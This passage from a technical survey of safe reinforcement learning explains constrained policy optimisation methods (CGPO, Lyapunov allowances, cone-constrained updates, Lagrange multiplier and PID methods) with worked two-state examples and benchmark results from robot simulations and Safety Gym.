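maximise g·Δθ subject to c + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ‖Δθ‖² ≤ δ.

The symbols g, b and c mean the same as before. The trust region limits the distance between parameters instead of the KL divergence, so the learner doesn't have to invert a large matrix H. If the forecast cost exceeds the safety threshold everywhere in the trust region, the learner takes a recovery step, as in CPO.

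When the current policy is feasible, the next one satisfies

J_C(θ′) ≤ d + ½εδ,

where ε is the largest curvature of the cost return along the step. The cart shows the effect of this extra term. With a threshold of 1.2, the forecast allows θ to fall to 0.159, where the true cost is 1.208.

The bound has no factor of 1/(1−γ)², but nobody knows ε for a neural network, so Dai and colleagues adjust δ during training. After each update, the learner compares the reward and cost forecasts with the measured results. It multiplies δ by 0.8 if the reward forecast was poor or if the cost forecast's error was large relative to the distance from the threshold, and by 1.25 if both forecasts were good. This rule reacts only after the new policy has run, so it can't prevent the first bad update.

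### Robot tasks and the need for a model

Dai and colleagues added limits on position or speed to four simulated robot tasks and trained every algorithm with five random seeds. They measured the share of updates near the threshold that violated the constraint, allowing a small tolerance. The table compares CGPO with CPO and two methods that learn a multiplier: APPO, which adds a term to damp oscillations, and SHAC-Lag, which uses gradients from the simulator.

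| Task | CGPO | CPO | APPO | SHAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4.0% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 46.3% |
| Reaching arm | 14.3% | 30.7% | 46.0% | 50.6% |
| Half-cheetah | 7.3% | none near the threshold | 18.3% | 65.9% |
| Ant | 6.4% | 24.6% | 9.5% | 57.5% |

CGPO had the fewest violations on every task. It also needed 8 to 42 per cent fewer simulation steps than the best competitor, although CPO and APPO, unlike CGPO, had no access to the simulator's derivatives. Dai and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the accurate forecast. But SHAC-Lag had the same kind of gradients and was among the worst on every task, so the constrained step must matter a great deal too. On the reaching arm, one in seven of CGPO's updates near the threshold still broke the limit.

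The method's need for derivatives restricts its use, because contact with the ground makes a robot's motion change abruptly. The forecasts were less accurate for the half-cheetah than on the toy task. A more basic objection is that anyone with an accurate simulator can safely run a candidate policy in it and measure its cost, so the forecast does more to save computing time than to protect people.

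CGPO would be more useful on a physical machine if it used a learned model. Dai and colleagues tested this by training a small network to predict the next state, reward and cost, and taking the derivatives from the network. CGPO improved its reward and kept to the limit on two tasks without usable derivatives, a swimming robot and a version of the toy task with a jagged cost. Training the model took extra time, and the gradients were imprecise. A model is also least reliable in states that the agent has rarely visited, and a new policy may reach those states.

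### Choosing the visits first

If the environment has finitely many states and known transition probabilities, the learner does not need to forecast the next policy's cost. It can solve the linear programme described earlier, in which return and cost are both linear in the visits x(s,a). *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) traces this formulation to work by Manne in 1960.

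The two-state example needs two changes to make the solution interesting. The detour still earns 1 but now reaches B only half the time, and entering the hazard in B earns 1 as well as costing 1. The agent can act independently in A and B, and the threshold is still 0.1. Without discounting, x is simply the expected number of times the agent takes an action, and the linear programme is:

maximise x(A, detour) + x(B, hazard)

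subject to

x(A, detour) + x(A, stop) = 1,

x(B, hazard) + x(B, pass) = 0.5 · x(A, detour),

x(B, hazard) ≤ 0.1,

with no x below zero. The first equation holds because every run starts in A, and the second because the agent can act in B only as often as it arrives there. The solution is to take the detour every time, so that x(A, detour) = 1, x(B, hazard) = 0.1 and x(B, pass) = 0.4. The return is 1.1.

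To recover the policy, divide the visits for each action by the total for its state:

π(hazard | B) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

The agent may enter the hazard one time in five when it is in B, because it reaches B in only half of its runs. The division is impossible for a state with zero visits, but *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that any choice will do in such a state, since the agent never reaches it.

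With discounting, there is one balance equation per state, which *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) calls the Bellman flow constraint:

Σ_a x(s,a) = (1−γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′).

All the constraints are linear, so the safe set is convex. The same linearity gives the problem a zero duality gap, which multiplier methods rely on. In the example, one safe policy takes the detour with probability 1 and enters the hazard with probability 0.2, and another has these probabilities swapped. Both have a cost of 0.1. Averaging their action probabilities gives 0.6 in both states and a cost of 0.18. Averaging their visits instead gives a cost of 0.1, and the policy recovered from this average takes the detour with probability 0.6 and enters the hazard with probability 1/3.

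### Confidence sets and a known safe policy

A real learner doesn't know that the detour reaches B half the time. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* handles this with confidence sets and a policy already known to be safe, such as a cautious rule-based controller for a car.

The learner counts how often each action led to each next state and puts a margin around every estimated probability. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. In the example, a learner that plans 10,000 runs and accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure needs about 3,300 detours to estimate the probability of reaching B to within 0.1. Estimated costs have the same kind of margin, but the example assumes that the cost of the hazard is known.

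Each new policy then comes from three calculations:

1. The learner shifts the visits towards actions with high optimistic rewards, then projects them onto the set of visits that could be safe given the data. This step uses the most favourable costs and transition probabilities, so that it doesn't exclude the best safe policy.
2. It calculates C_max, the highest cost that the resulting candidate could have under any plausible probabilities.
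3. If C_max exceeds the threshold d, it mixes the candidate with the known safe policy, whose cost c₀ is below d. It uses the safe policy with probability

ψ = (C_max − d) / (C_max − c₀).

The expected cost is then at most (1 − ψ)C_max + ψc₀, which equals d. If no visits could be safe given the data, the learner runs the safe policy.

Suppose the learner knows only that the detour reaches B with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4, entering the hazard a quarter of the time would be safe, so a policy that does this can be the candidate. At 0.6, its cost would be 0.15. If the safe policy always takes the detour and never enters the hazard, c₀ is zero and ψ is 1/3. The candidate's true cost is 0.125, above the threshold, but the mixture's is 0.083. The mixture earns 1.083, compared with 1.1 for the best safe policy.

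With high probability, all the margins hold throughout training, which makes every executed policy safe if "policy" includes the random draw of a candidate. The learner draws one candidate at the start of each run and follows it to the end, so two thirds of these runs use a candidate that breaks the threshold. By the same standard, the learner that alternated between costs of 0 and 0.2 would be safe if it chose between them by tossing a coin before each run. The guarantee limits the expected cost of every run, as calculated before the draw, so it is stronger than a limit on the average over training.

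The method also handles several rewards at once, such as speed and energy use, and finds a policy that suits a given preference among them. This requires the best safe value of each reward, so the method trains an additional policy for each one under the same safety rule. A second version explores once and can then compute a safe policy for any preference without further runs.

Both versions require a known strictly safe policy. If its cost is unknown, the learner first runs it until the measured cost is clearly below the threshold. If no safe policy is known, the learner has to find one, and the total violation during this phase is at most a constant.

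The paper contains no experiments. Its bound on the lost reward shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, but it starts out very large. In a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, runs of 20 steps, a cost of up to 1 per step, and a safe policy whose cost is 2 below the threshold, the largest term falls to 1 only after about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ runs, even without the constants and logarithms that the theorem leaves out. Like most worst-case bounds, this one probably overstates how many runs an ordinary problem would require.

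### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks

An earlier method for a single reward, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), solves a linear programme with one unknown for every combination of state, action and time step. The simulated ant in Dai and colleagues' tests is described by 27 measurements, so dividing each into just ten levels would give 10²⁷ states. Almost none would recur, so the counts would stay at zero and the margins would never shrink.

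The policy recovered from the visits also needs separate action probabilities for each state, which a network that shares weights between states may be unable to represent. If one boldness parameter p governs both states in the example, the cost is 0.5p² and the best safe value is p ≈ 0.447. That earns about 0.55, half the linear programme's optimum. Averaging the visits of two such policies generally gives visits that no value of p can produce, so the safe set is no longer convex.

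*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. It describes each state and action by a short list of features and assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in them. What the agent learns in one state then narrows the margins in similar states. The computation doesn't grow with the number of states, whereas a linear programme's would, making it impractical here. The estimates are clipped to a sensible range, after which they may not correspond to any possible visits, so the usual multiplier method can't be used. The learner instead searches for the smallest weight on safety at which the candidate policy passes a pessimistic test.

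If even a very large weight fails the test, the learner runs the known safe policy. The number of these runs grows only logarithmically. The learner uses no random mixture, since every candidate it runs has itself passed the test. But the features have to be known in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) comes closer to deep learning by building confidence sets from learned statistical models of the environment. It starts from a cautious policy that is safe under every model in the initial set. Its safety guarantee assumes that the models are well calibrated, meaning that with high probability the true dynamics stay inside the confidence sets throughout training. Calibration follows from a standard inequality about averages if the model is a table of counts, but it remains an assumption for a neural network, and checking it in unfamiliar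 states would require data from those states.

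## Lyapunov methods: replacing one overall threshold by a check in every state

A safety threshold limits the total cost of a run, but it isn't obvious how much of that cost a policy may incur in any one state. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) derives a limit for each state from a policy that the engineer already knows to be safe. The limit applies to the expected cost from that state to the end of the run. A new policy that stays within the limit in every state also keeps its total cost within the threshold, so the learner doesn't have to predict which states the policy will visit.

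### An allowance for each state

The allowance L(s) is a Lyapunov function. Control engineers use such functions to prove that a system is stable, by finding an energy-like quantity that the system keeps losing. Here the quantity is the remaining cost budget. L must never be negative, must be zero once a run has ended, and must be at most d in the starting state s₀. A policy π keeps to the allowance if, in every state s,

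Σ_a π(a|s) [ C(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) L(s′) ] ≤ L(s).

On average, the cost of the next action plus the allowance of the next state must not exceed the allowance of the current state. Discounting multiplies the next state's allowance, L(s′), by γ.

To see why the total stays within d, follow a run of π and write C_t for the cost at step t. In s₀, the condition gives

L(s₀) ≥ E[ C₀ + L(s₁) ].

The same condition holds in s₁, whichever state that turns out to be, so

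L(s₀) ≥ E[ C₀ + C₁ + L(s₂) ].

Repeating this until the end of the run, where L is zero, leaves only costs on the right-hand side. Therefore J_C(π) ≤ L(s₀) ≤ d. The proof doesn't use the state-visitation distribution or require π to be close to any earlier policy.

### Where the allowance comes from

Chow and colleagues start from a safe baseline policy π_B, normally the current policy, whose unused budget is d − J_C(π_B). They divide this budget among the states by adding a fictitious cost ε(s), called the slack, to each visit to state s. L(s) is then the expected sum of real costs and slack when the agent follows the baseline from s. If the slack uses up the whole budget, L(s₀) equals d.

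The baseline meets the condition in each state with ε(s) to spare, and the new policy can use this room:

Σ_a ( π(a|s) − π_B(a|s) ) Q_L(s,a) ≤ ε(s),

where Q_L(s,a) is the expected cost plus slack of taking action a in s and following the baseline afterwards.

In the two-state example with separate parameters, let the baseline take the detour with probability 0.2 and enter the hazard with probability 0.2. Its cost return is 0.04, so 0.06 of the budget is unused. It visits A once and B 0.2 times per run, so an equal slack in both states is 0.06/1.2 = 0.05. The allowances are

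L(B) = 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 and L(A) = 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.1.

In B, the new policy may enter the hazard with probability up to 0.25. In A, the probability of the detour times L(B) must be at most 0.1, so the policy may take the detour with probability up to 0.4. If the new policy reaches both limits, its cost is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, exactly the threshold. Dividing the budget differently gives different limits.

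| Slack | Highest detour probability | Highest hazard probability | Cost at both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in A and B | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| All in A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All in B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Any policy that meets the conditions in a row is safe, but each row also excludes some safe policies. A policy with a detour probability of 0.6 and a hazard probability of 0.1 has a cost of only 0.06, yet it fails in all three rows. The condition in A assumes that the cost in B is at least the baseline's, even when the new policy is more careful there.

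The last row has the largest total slack, because slack in a rarely visited state uses up little of the budget. Chow and colleagues derive this solution from a linear programme, but here it would leave no room for more detours. Their learning algorithms use equal slack.

The learner then picks the policy with the best expected reward within these limits, makes it the new baseline and recalculates the allowances. With exact values, every policy is safe and earns at least as much as the one before, but the sequence may converge to a policy far from the optimum. If the hazard probability stays at 0.2, the detour probability in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.47 and 0.49, approaching 0.5. The best policy earns twice the return of this limit, with zero cost. Nothing in the update favours caution in B, because caution there earns no reward. If the learner broke ties in favour of lower cost,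 it would reach the best policy in two updates.

Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable allowance admits the best policy if the baseline is already close to it. A baseline with both probabilities at 0.2 is close enough only if it is within 0.0075 of the best policy's action probabilities in both states. They note that this condition is hard to verify because the best policy is unknown.

The first test of the Lyapunov method used a 25 × 25 grid, where a robot had to reach a goal while passing through at most five obstacles on average. With known transition probabilities, the method stayed safe and performed well at every obstacle density. A simpler method gave every step an equal share of the budget, or 5/200 = 0.025 for runs of up to 200 steps. It was also safe, but it barely improved on the cautious initial policy. A multiplier method came close to the best return but began to break the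 constraint as obstacles became denser. On a 60 × 60 grid, the linear programme over state visits took more than 9,500 seconds, and the Lyapunov method about 1,500.

Chow and colleagues also trained neural networks on the grid without giving them the transition probabilities. Once a network had found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe. However, training started from a random policy, so the guarantee did not cover the search for the first safe one. An engineer could instead start from the policy with the lowest possible cost, but on an unknown system the agent would first have to learn that policy.

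### Projecting the parameters

The 2018 method solves a small optimisation problem in each state and needs a finite list of actions. But a robot's motors accept a continuous range of commands, and its sensors can report infinitely many states, each with its own condition. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, by Chow, Nachum and colleagues, presents two ways to combine these conditions with policy gradients.

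One is to project the parameters. The learner replaces each condition by its straight-line approximation in θ, averages these over the states that the current policy has visited, and takes the best reward step that satisfies the average. With discounting, equal slack is

ε = (1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_B)),

and Chow and colleagues show that the averaged condition is then the linear cost constraint of CPO.

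So the averaging brings back the problem that the separate conditions had solved. In the two-state example with a shared parameter, CPO's constraint permits the unsafe step from p = 0.2 to p = 0.35. Separate conditions with the equal slack from the table would have stopped the learner at p = 0.25, where the cost is 0.0625. The parameter projection still has one practical advantage over CPO, because it also works with algorithms that reuse data from older policies.

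### Projecting the action

The other way is to correct each action before the agent takes it and leave the parameters alone. The policy network outputs an action a_θ, and a final "safety layer" replaces it with the nearest action that meets the condition in the current state. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) took this idea from Dalal and colleagues, who had used a safety layer for limits that apply to a single step. They used the allowance to extend the method to limits on the total cost of a run.

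Let a_B be the baseline's action in the current state and g the gradient of the expected future cost with respect to the action, measured at a_B. The approximate condition is g·(a − a_B) ≤ ε, and the nearest action that satisfies it is

a = a_θ − λg, with λ = max( 0, (g·(a_θ − a_B) − ε) / (g·g) ).

Suppose a robot's action consists of a forward speed and a turning speed, the baseline's action is (0.5, 0), the gradient is (2, 1) and the slack is 0.1. The network outputs (0.9, 0.2), which would raise the expected cost by 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.0. This is 0.9 more than the slack, so λ = 0.9/5 = 0.18 and the robot executes (0.54, 0.02), which raises the expected cost by 0.1.

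The formula is simple enough to be part of the network, so an ordinary policy gradient algorithm can train the network and the safety layer together. The published version also lets the engineer pull the corrected action further towards the baseline action.

Equal slack can make the correction very strict. With γ = 0.99, the slack is only 1 per cent of the unused budget. A learner whose expected cost is 10 below the threshold may add no more than 0.1 to the expected future cost in any state, even if it visits that state only once per run and could safely take a larger risk there.

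### Simulated robots and an office

Chow and colleagues combined both projections with two standard algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns from the current policy's data, while DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) also reuses older data. They compared these combinations with the unconstrained algorithms and with a tuned multiplier method, using ten random seeds per task.

In one task, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" earned reward for running but could exceed a speed of 1 in at most 50 of 200 steps. The other tasks were versions of Circle and Gather from the original CPO experiments. The Lyapunov methods soon brought the cost below the threshold and kept it there. The unconstrained algorithms broke the constraints, and the multiplier method's cost swung around the limit. Projecting the action often led to faster learning and fewer violations than projecting the parameters.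 DDPG usually learned faster than PPO but had more trouble with the constraints. With DDPG in Circle, the multiplier method earned a much higher return than the Lyapunov methods but committed more violations.

These tests were fairly lenient. The point mass in Gather was allowed to hit two bombs per run with PPO and four with DDPG, at least ten times the limits that Achiam and colleagues had set for Gather. The reward also included a penalty of 10 per bomb, so it already discouraged collisions. The comparison with CPO is weak too, because Chow and colleagues did not run CPO itself. They instead used their own parameter projection with PPO, without CPO's line search.

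In the more realistic navigation task, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away using a laser scanner and no map. The cost measured the energy of collisions, so the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. In simulation, the Lyapunov methods reached the goal within the collision threshold more often than the unconstrained and multiplier methods, including in a larger building with goals up to 15 metres away. But every method, including the Lyapunov ones, ended training with an average cost above the threshold of 100. Chow and colleagues blame errors in the learned values, the randomness of the task and possibly too strict a threshold.

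The policy with action projection then drove a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms and moves at up to 7 kilometres per hour. The robot travelled 500 metres through an office, completing 12 tasks five times each, and avoided furniture and people. It wobbled, probably because its wheels slipped, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. The test is encouraging evidence about one finished policy, but it does not show that the updates were safe, and it included no other method for comparison.

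### Errors in the learned costs

The proof assumes that the learner has the exact cost values. If the learner uses a hazard cost of 0.5 instead of 1 in the two-state example, it overestimates the unused budget and sets the allowances too high relative to the hazard cost it uses. The conditions then permit a detour probability of 0.6 and a hazard probability of 0.33. The learner calculates a cost of 0.1 for this policy, but the true cost is 0.2.

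In the preprint, Chow and colleagues wrote of "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction for every policy update". In the published version, they drop the word "guaranteeing" and state that the neural-network algorithms have no provable safety guarantee. As a remedy, they suggest tightening the threshold by a safety factor and, after a violation, taking recovery steps like CPO's.

The linear approximation in the safety layer adds another error, but some systems don't need the approximation. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), most earlier work assumed that a system's motion depends linearly on the control input, whereas the 2018 method starts from a general CMDP. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses linearity in the control input. In the mechanical systems it considers, the Lyapunov function's rate of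 change is linear in the motor torque, so the projection has a simple, exact formula. The Lyapunov function still comes from a neural network.

### Safe now or safe from here on

An allowance still limits only the expected cost. A stricter aim is for the agent never to violate a constraint. To that end, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* distinguishes two sets of states. The safe set contains the states that currently satisfy every constraint. A policy's feasible set contains only the safe states from which that policy will never leave the safe set.

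A car is 20 metres from a wall and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres to stop, so it will crash under any policy, even though its current state is in the safe set. At 15 metres per second it needs about 14 metres at full braking, but about 28 metres if the policy brakes half as hard. This state is feasible for a policy that brakes fully and infeasible for one that brakes half as hard.

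The method learns a risk value F that tells these cases apart. Let u(s) be zero if state s satisfies all constraints, and otherwise a number below 1 that grows with the violation. Then

F(s) = u(s) + γ(1 − u(s)) · E[ F(s′) ].

F is zero exactly when the policy stays safe from s onwards. In the limiting case where u jumps to 1 at any violation, and with a deterministic policy, F equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.9, F is 0.35 ten steps before a crash and 0.9 one step before it, so F warns of the violation increasingly strongly as it approaches.

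Each update uses two gradients: g, which points towards more reward, and h, which points towards less risk. If they conflict, the learner removes from each the part that opposes the other, then adds the remainders with weights that balance their lengths. The possible weighted sums form a cone of directions. For g = (1, 0) and h = (−0.6, 0.8), the remainders are (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8), and equal weights give a step along (0.32, 0.64). This direction has a positive inner product with both g and h, so a small step increases reward and reduces risk. Uchibe and Doya's gradient projection would only keep the risk roughly constant.

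The finite-step theorem guarantees that, after a limited number of updates, the average risk over starting states comes within a chosen tolerance of the lowest the allowed parameters can achieve, and stays there. Later, the policy also reaches a point where no small change offers much more reward without more risk. The theorem assumes exact gradients, bounded curvature, a small constant step size and parameters that stay in a bounded region. It also assumes that the risk gradient is never small while the risk is well above its minimum, which rules out flat stretches where learning would stall. For small tolerances, halving the tolerance multiplies the bound on the number of updates by 16.

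This guarantee does not need a safe starting policy, but it has no threshold d. Policies run before the risk has fallen may be dangerous, and the lowest achievable risk may be above zero. The learner can also give up reward that a threshold would allow, because it follows h alone when the two gradients are almost exactly opposed. In the two-state example with a shared parameter, this would push p almost to zero, although the threshold permits 0.316.

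In a simulated braking task, the method (CCPO) avoided the obstacle from all 15 test positions, and its driving cost was on average 1.05 per cent above the optimum. CPO also avoided the obstacle every time, but its driving cost was 39 per cent above the optimum. A multiplier method and two others failed from at least one position. The next table shows the violation rate and the return on four navigation tasks during the last tenth of training, averaged over five seeds. FRI (feasible region iteration) is an earlier method that also learns which states a policy can keep safe.

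| Task | CCPO | CPO | Multiplier method | FRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 4.9%, 23.7 | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.5%, 19.3 | 4.8%, 18.1 |
| Car | 0.5%, 28.6 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 48.5%, 25.8 | 6.6%, 30.7 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 3.3%, 21.9 | 8.3%, 10.1 |
| Racing car | 4.5%, 13.9 | 26.1%, 17.7 | 17.6%, 3.3 | 83.6%, 25.9 |

CPO and the multiplier method aim to limit average cost rather than to avoid all violations, which probably explains part of their high violation rates. FRI is the closer comparison, and CCPO had clearly fewer violations than FRI on three of the four tasks. The theorem does not cover these runs, because the practical algorithm estimates both gradients from samples and learns F with a neural network. In the braking task, the learned boundary between feasible and infeasible states was least accurate in states the agent had rarely visited.

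## Lagrange multipliers: putting a price on danger and adjusting it

Subtracting a fixed penalty for cost from the reward works badly because nobody knows before training how large the penalty should be. Multiplier methods start with a guess and correct it during training.

### The alternating update

The Lagrangian combines return and cost into one quantity,

J(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d),

in which the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of runs, the learner makes two updates:

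θ ← θ + η(∇J − λ∇J_C),

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(J_C − d)).

The first is an ordinary policy gradient step on the reward minus λ times the cost. The second raises λ if the measured cost exceeds the safety threshold and lowers it otherwise. Researchers call this a primal-dual method because θ is the primal variable and λ the dual variable. It needs no trust region, projection or matrix inversion, and an engineer can add it to almost any policy gradient algorithm.

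In the two-state example with a shared parameter, the return is p, the cost return is p² and the threshold is 0.1, so the policy gradient is 1 − 2λp. This gradient must be zero at the best safe policy, p ≈ 0.316, so the correct multiplier is λ = 1/(2 × 0.316) ≈ 1.58.

Suppose the learner starts at p = 0.2 and λ = 0, with step sizes of 0.05 for p and 1 for λ. The first two updates raise p to 0.25 and then 0.30. Both policies are safe, so λ stays at zero and no penalty slows the third update, which raises p to 0.35. This policy is unsafe, but the learner increases λ only after running it, and then only to 0.0225.

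| Update | p | Cost return | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.123 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.488 | 0.238 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.559 | 0.312 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.434 | 0.188 | 1.84 |
| 20 | 0.318 | 0.101 | 1.98 |
| 28 | 0.272 | 0.074 | 1.82 |

The learner runs 18 unsafe policies in a row, and the worst has three times the permitted cost. When the cost falls back to the threshold, λ is already above its correct value, so the policy becomes too cautious. The cost crosses the threshold once more at update 50, by about 2 per cent at most, and then settles.

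A better initial λ helps less than one might expect, because λ falls while the policy is safe. If the learner starts at p = 0.2 with λ at its correct value of 1.58, λ has dropped to 1.36 by the time p reaches the threshold, and the cost return then climbs to 0.118. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that λ can drift from the correct value even when it starts there, because each update only partly optimises the policy. *SGPC* (2026) describes the same pattern in newer algorithms that reuse old data, where λ falls once the policy is safe, the reward dominates the updates again and violations recur.

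The update rule also implies a minimum amount of violation. Unless λ hits zero, it equals its starting value plus η_λ times the sum of all excesses, with safe policies counting as negative. A learner that starts from λ = 0 can reach λ = 1.58 only after a net excess of 1.58/η_λ. With η_λ = 1, that is the combined excess of 16 policies at twice the permitted cost. The same sum explains why the older guarantees that Müller and colleagues criticised covered only the weak measure of violation, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones. If λ stays bounded, so does the net excess, but the policies can still swing far above and below the threshold.

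### When one price is enough

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a CMDP has a single Lagrange multiplier that leads to the right answer. Many other constrained problems have no such multiplier.

For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. D(λ) is never below the best safe return, because a safe policy has J_C ≤ d, which makes its Lagrangian at least as large as its return. The duality gap is the minimum of D minus the best safe return. In the example, D(λ) = 1/(4λ) + 0.1λ for λ > 0.5. D is smallest at λ ≈ 1.58, where it equals the best safe return, 0.316, so the gap is zero.

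The proof relies on the state visits described earlier. Let P(d) be the best return possible under threshold d. Take the best policies for two different thresholds and average their visits. Some policy has these averaged visits, and since return and cost are linear in them, its return and cost are the averages of the original two. P is therefore a concave function of the threshold, which means that it lies on or below its tangent at d. If λ is the slope of that tangent, every policy satisfies

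J ≤ P(J_C) ≤ P(d) + λ(J_C − d).

Moving the last term to the left shows that no policy's Lagrangian with this λ exceeds P(d), so the duality gap is zero. Because λ is the slope, it is the extra return per unit of loosening when the threshold is loosened slightly. In the example, P(d) = √d, and relaxing the threshold from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the best return from 0.316 to 0.332.

The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs. It also requires Slater's condition, which is that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the threshold. If the example's threshold were zero, no policy would meet this condition, and because the slope of √d is infinite at zero, no finite multiplier would be large enough to enforce the constraint.

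The theorem also assumes that the learner can choose any policy at all. For a neural network, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by

(R + λR_C) · ε/(1−γ),

where R and R_C are the largest reward and cost, λ is the correct price for a slightly stricter threshold, and ε measures how closely the network can match an arbitrary policy's action probabilities in the worst state. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99, λ = 1.58 and rewards and costs of at most 1, the bound is about 2.6, on a scale where returns can reach 100. But Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't match arbitrary policies.

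In their experiment, an agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99 per cent probability. When the learner computed the exact best policy for each value of the multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When it took only one policy gradient step per value, the gap shrank more slowly. When the researchers merged neighbouring grid squares into one state, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grid the agent never learned a successful policy.

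### Why the theorem doesn't make training safe

The theorem describes the optimum but not the policies the learner runs before reaching it. Paternain and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can find the right λ by repeatedly training a nearly optimal policy for the current λ and then adjusting λ. The algorithm starts at λ = 0, so it first looks for the policy with the highest reward, regardless of danger. In the example this is p = 1, which enters the hazard in every run. The next two policies have costs of 0.31 and 0.20, and the cost keeps falling towards 0.1 but never goes below it. Every policy in this sequence is unsafe, even though the convergence theorem holds.

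Even the correct multiplier may not identify a safe policy. In the version of the example used for the linear programme, the detour reaches B half the time, and entering the hazard gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If the multiplier is below 1, the best policy always enters the hazard, and its expected cost is 0.5. If the multiplier is above 1, the best policy never enters. At exactly 1, every probability of entering is equally good, but only probabilities up to 0.2 are safe. A learner that fully optimises its policy for each multiplier will therefore jump between expected costs of 0 and 0.5. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a case of this kind, in which no fixed weighting of the rewards produces the best policy even though the duality gap is zero.

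The gap can also reappear when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the policy must satisfy the constraint for every transition probability in a range. The gap is zero only if the range shrinks to a single value.

### Safety Gym

The main evidence in favour of simple multiplier methods came from the Safety Gym benchmark. Ray and colleagues combined three simulated robots with three tasks. Point moves in a plane, Car has two driven wheels and Doggo walks on four legs. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons and push a box to a target. Each of the nine combinations has one version without dangers, one with some and one with many, which makes 9 unconstrained environments for debugging and 18 constrained ones. The dangers include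 the marked areas and vases mentioned earlier, as well as pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

Each test episode lasted 1,000 steps, of which at most 25 on average could be unsafe. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. Ray and colleagues added multipliers to two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and compared these versions with the unconstrained ones and with CPO. The table shows results at the end of training, averaged over all 18 environments, with unconstrained PPO set to 1.

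| Method | Return | Excess over the threshold | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods removed nearly all of the excess cost. CPO failed to enforce the limit, so its higher return does not count in its favour.

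Adding a multiplier greatly reduced return, though. TRPO with a multiplier reached 57 per cent of unconstrained PPO's return with the Point robot but only 5 per cent with Doggo, and PPO with a multiplier got no return with Doggo. These policies met the threshold largely by failing at the task. The researchers tuned the settings by hand and caution that the scores aren't the best each method can do. They also note that algorithms that don't store old data have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

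The averages also don't show how the cost changes over time. When Stooke and colleagues ran the plain multiplier method on Safety Gym, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the environments.

Later benchmarks build on Safety Gym. *GUARD* (2023) combines it with two collections of learning code so researchers can compare algorithms on one platform. Safety Gymnasium, which most newer comparisons use, has similar navigation tasks and adds running robots with a speed limit.

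### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues noticed that the multiplier update is what engineers call an integral controller, one that reacts to the running total of past errors. Badly tuned integral controllers oscillate, with the control a quarter of a cycle behind the error. The two-state example shows this lag, since the cost peaks at update 9 but λ peaks at update 20, when the cost is almost back at the threshold.

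The standard remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. Let Δ = J_C − d be the current excess, I the running total of Δ (never allowed below zero), and ∂ the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The new rule is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the usual update. The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the threshold and lowers it as soon as the excess is gone. The derivative term can raise the multiplier while the cost is still below the threshold but rising quickly.

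The effect of the proportional term is easiest to see if p and λ change continuously. In the example, the integral and proportional terms together give

p̈ + (2λ + 4K_P p²) ṗ + 2K_I p(p² − 0.1) = 0,

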